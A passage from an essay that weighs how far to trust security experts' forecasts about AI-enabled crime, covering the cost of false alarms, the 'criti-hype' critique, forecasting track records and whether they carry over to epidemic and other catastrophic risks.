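The other main argument is that false alarms cost little. Suppose a company requires staff to call back to confirm any large transfer. The rule costs $10,000 a year in lost time and would prevent a $25 million fraud. It pays for itself if the chance of such a fraud is more than 1 in 2,500 a year, so adopting it could be wise even for a company that doubts almost everything it hears about deepfakes.

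Correctly explaining how AI would change crime is a better reason to trust security experts than correctly predicting that criminals would use AI more, since the direction of a trend is the easiest thing to predict. Defenders can use such an explanation to decide where to look for attacks. For example, it helped to know that AI would make it worthwhile to attack small firms, even without knowing how many firms or when.

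The reply to the argument that false alarms do little harm is stronger. Each precaution may take little time or money, but a security team that receives a hundred warnings a month can't act on all of them, and time spent on one leaves less for the others. A hospital that buys a product against self-rewriting malware may put off replacing its old login system, which is a more likely way in for attackers.

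The harm a false alarm does depends on what the expert recommends. Much of the NCSC's advice is to install updates quickly and control who can log in. Those steps also stop human attackers, so an organisation that follows the advice loses little if the NCSC is wrong about AI. A precaution that helps only if the forecast is right needs a much more reliable forecast. Laws that restrict who may publish an AI model are a clear example, because they burden every legitimate user and are hard to reverse.

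### The charge of hype

Hughes, Collier and Thomas, who carried out the Cambridge-led forum study, make the sharpest case against deferring to security experts. They object to "criti-hype", in which people who warn about AI make it sound more powerful than it is. They argue that this helps AI companies attract investment and encourages regulation that only large, established companies can comply with. They also think that security companies and AI developers have an incentive to present a few criminals' experiments as a major trend. Their main recommendation to industry, police and policymakers is "don't panic". They consider the use of AI for harassment, especially of women, a more urgent problem than its effect on traditional cybercrime.

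Some of the record supports doubts about security experts. The withdrawn 80% figure misled security professionals for months, and the UCL delegates ranked driverless vehicles as weapons highly but left out sexual deepfakes. If police forces had set their budgets by that list, they would have spent money on the wrong threats.

The claim about investment and regulation is harder to assess. Hughes and colleagues studied forum posts, which can show what criminals did with AI but not why companies issue warnings or how legislators respond to them. The claim is a reasonable suspicion about motives rather than one of their findings. A self-serving warning can also be true. Anthropic had a commercial interest in how the public saw its models, but it was also the first to report the extortion of 17 organisations.

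The advice "Don't panic" has held up only in part. It was good advice to anyone who thought AI had made ordinary defences useless, and the NCSC still said in November 2026 that those defences would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. But anyone who took it as a forecast for the autumn would have been badly prepared, because the forum data end in July 2026, before the rise in automated break-ins. The three researchers limited their conclusion to that period and warned that open forums reveal little about closed groups and larger criminal organisations.

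The sceptics' predictions are no easier to score than the alarmists', so anyone who distrusts the warnings because they are vague has the same reason to distrust the reassurances. Hughes and colleagues wrote that if AI transforms legitimate business, new criminal markets will probably emerge at that point. They didn't say how anyone would recognise a transformation or how soon the markets would follow.

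The older forecasts don't help someone who has to choose between two precautions, because they attach the same "may" to both. Their defenders can fairly reply that the forecasts were meant to prompt precautions, not to score well for accuracy. But the NCSC's assessments show that a public body can attach probabilities to its warnings without losing its audience.

### Whether the record carries over to rarer risks

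Some people who warn about AI-enabled crime also warn about far larger dangers, such as an engineered epidemic or the loss of control over AI systems. Their record on fraud and hacking may not be a good test of their judgement on these dangers.

The best available evidence suggests that accuracy on short-term forecasts is a weak test of whom to believe about risks as far off as 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament with their views on long-term risks to humanity. The correlations were all close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were about as alarmed as inaccurate ones. Only 38 questions had been settled, so a modest relationship could still emerge.

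Forecasters also get more feedback on fraud than on catastrophes. The FBI publishes new fraud totals every year, so a forecaster can see a mistake and correct it, as the machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment did. Catastrophes are so rare that forecasts of them are nearly untestable. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match expert teams at solving problems in virology, among other tests. The chance of twenty years without such an epidemic is 94% (0.997²⁰) if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 74% if it is 1.5%. Twenty years without one would therefore do little to show which estimate was right, although one is five times the other.

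Some lessons from cybercrime depend on features that other risks lack. AI helped beginners less than forecasters expected, largely because beginners could already rent malware from other criminals. There is no comparable market in pandemic viruses, so a lack of skill is probably a bigger obstacle there, and removing it could matter more. But very few people want to start an epidemic, whereas fraud attracts huge numbers of people because it is profitable. Asking what an attacker could already do without AI is useful for both risks, but the answers may be opposite.

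The tendency to misjudge the pace of AI is more likely to carry over to other AI risks, because it concerns the technology rather than the crime. Epoch AI's forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many of them had doubted that models could give much help to people without expertise. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated such help in another study. An expert can therefore be right about how an epidemic would start but wrong by years about when AI could contribute to one.

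Choosing which experts to ask is also harder for these risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports "urgent concerns" about catastrophic risk among 111 national security experts. These concerns are not forecasts, and the Future of Life Institute, which exists to reduce such risks, partnered on the survey and supported it.

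Events larger than any known AI fraud but smaller than a global catastrophe would be a better test. In the 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050 and, if one happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance of one by 2031, so if none has happened by then, that will count only slightly against the experts.
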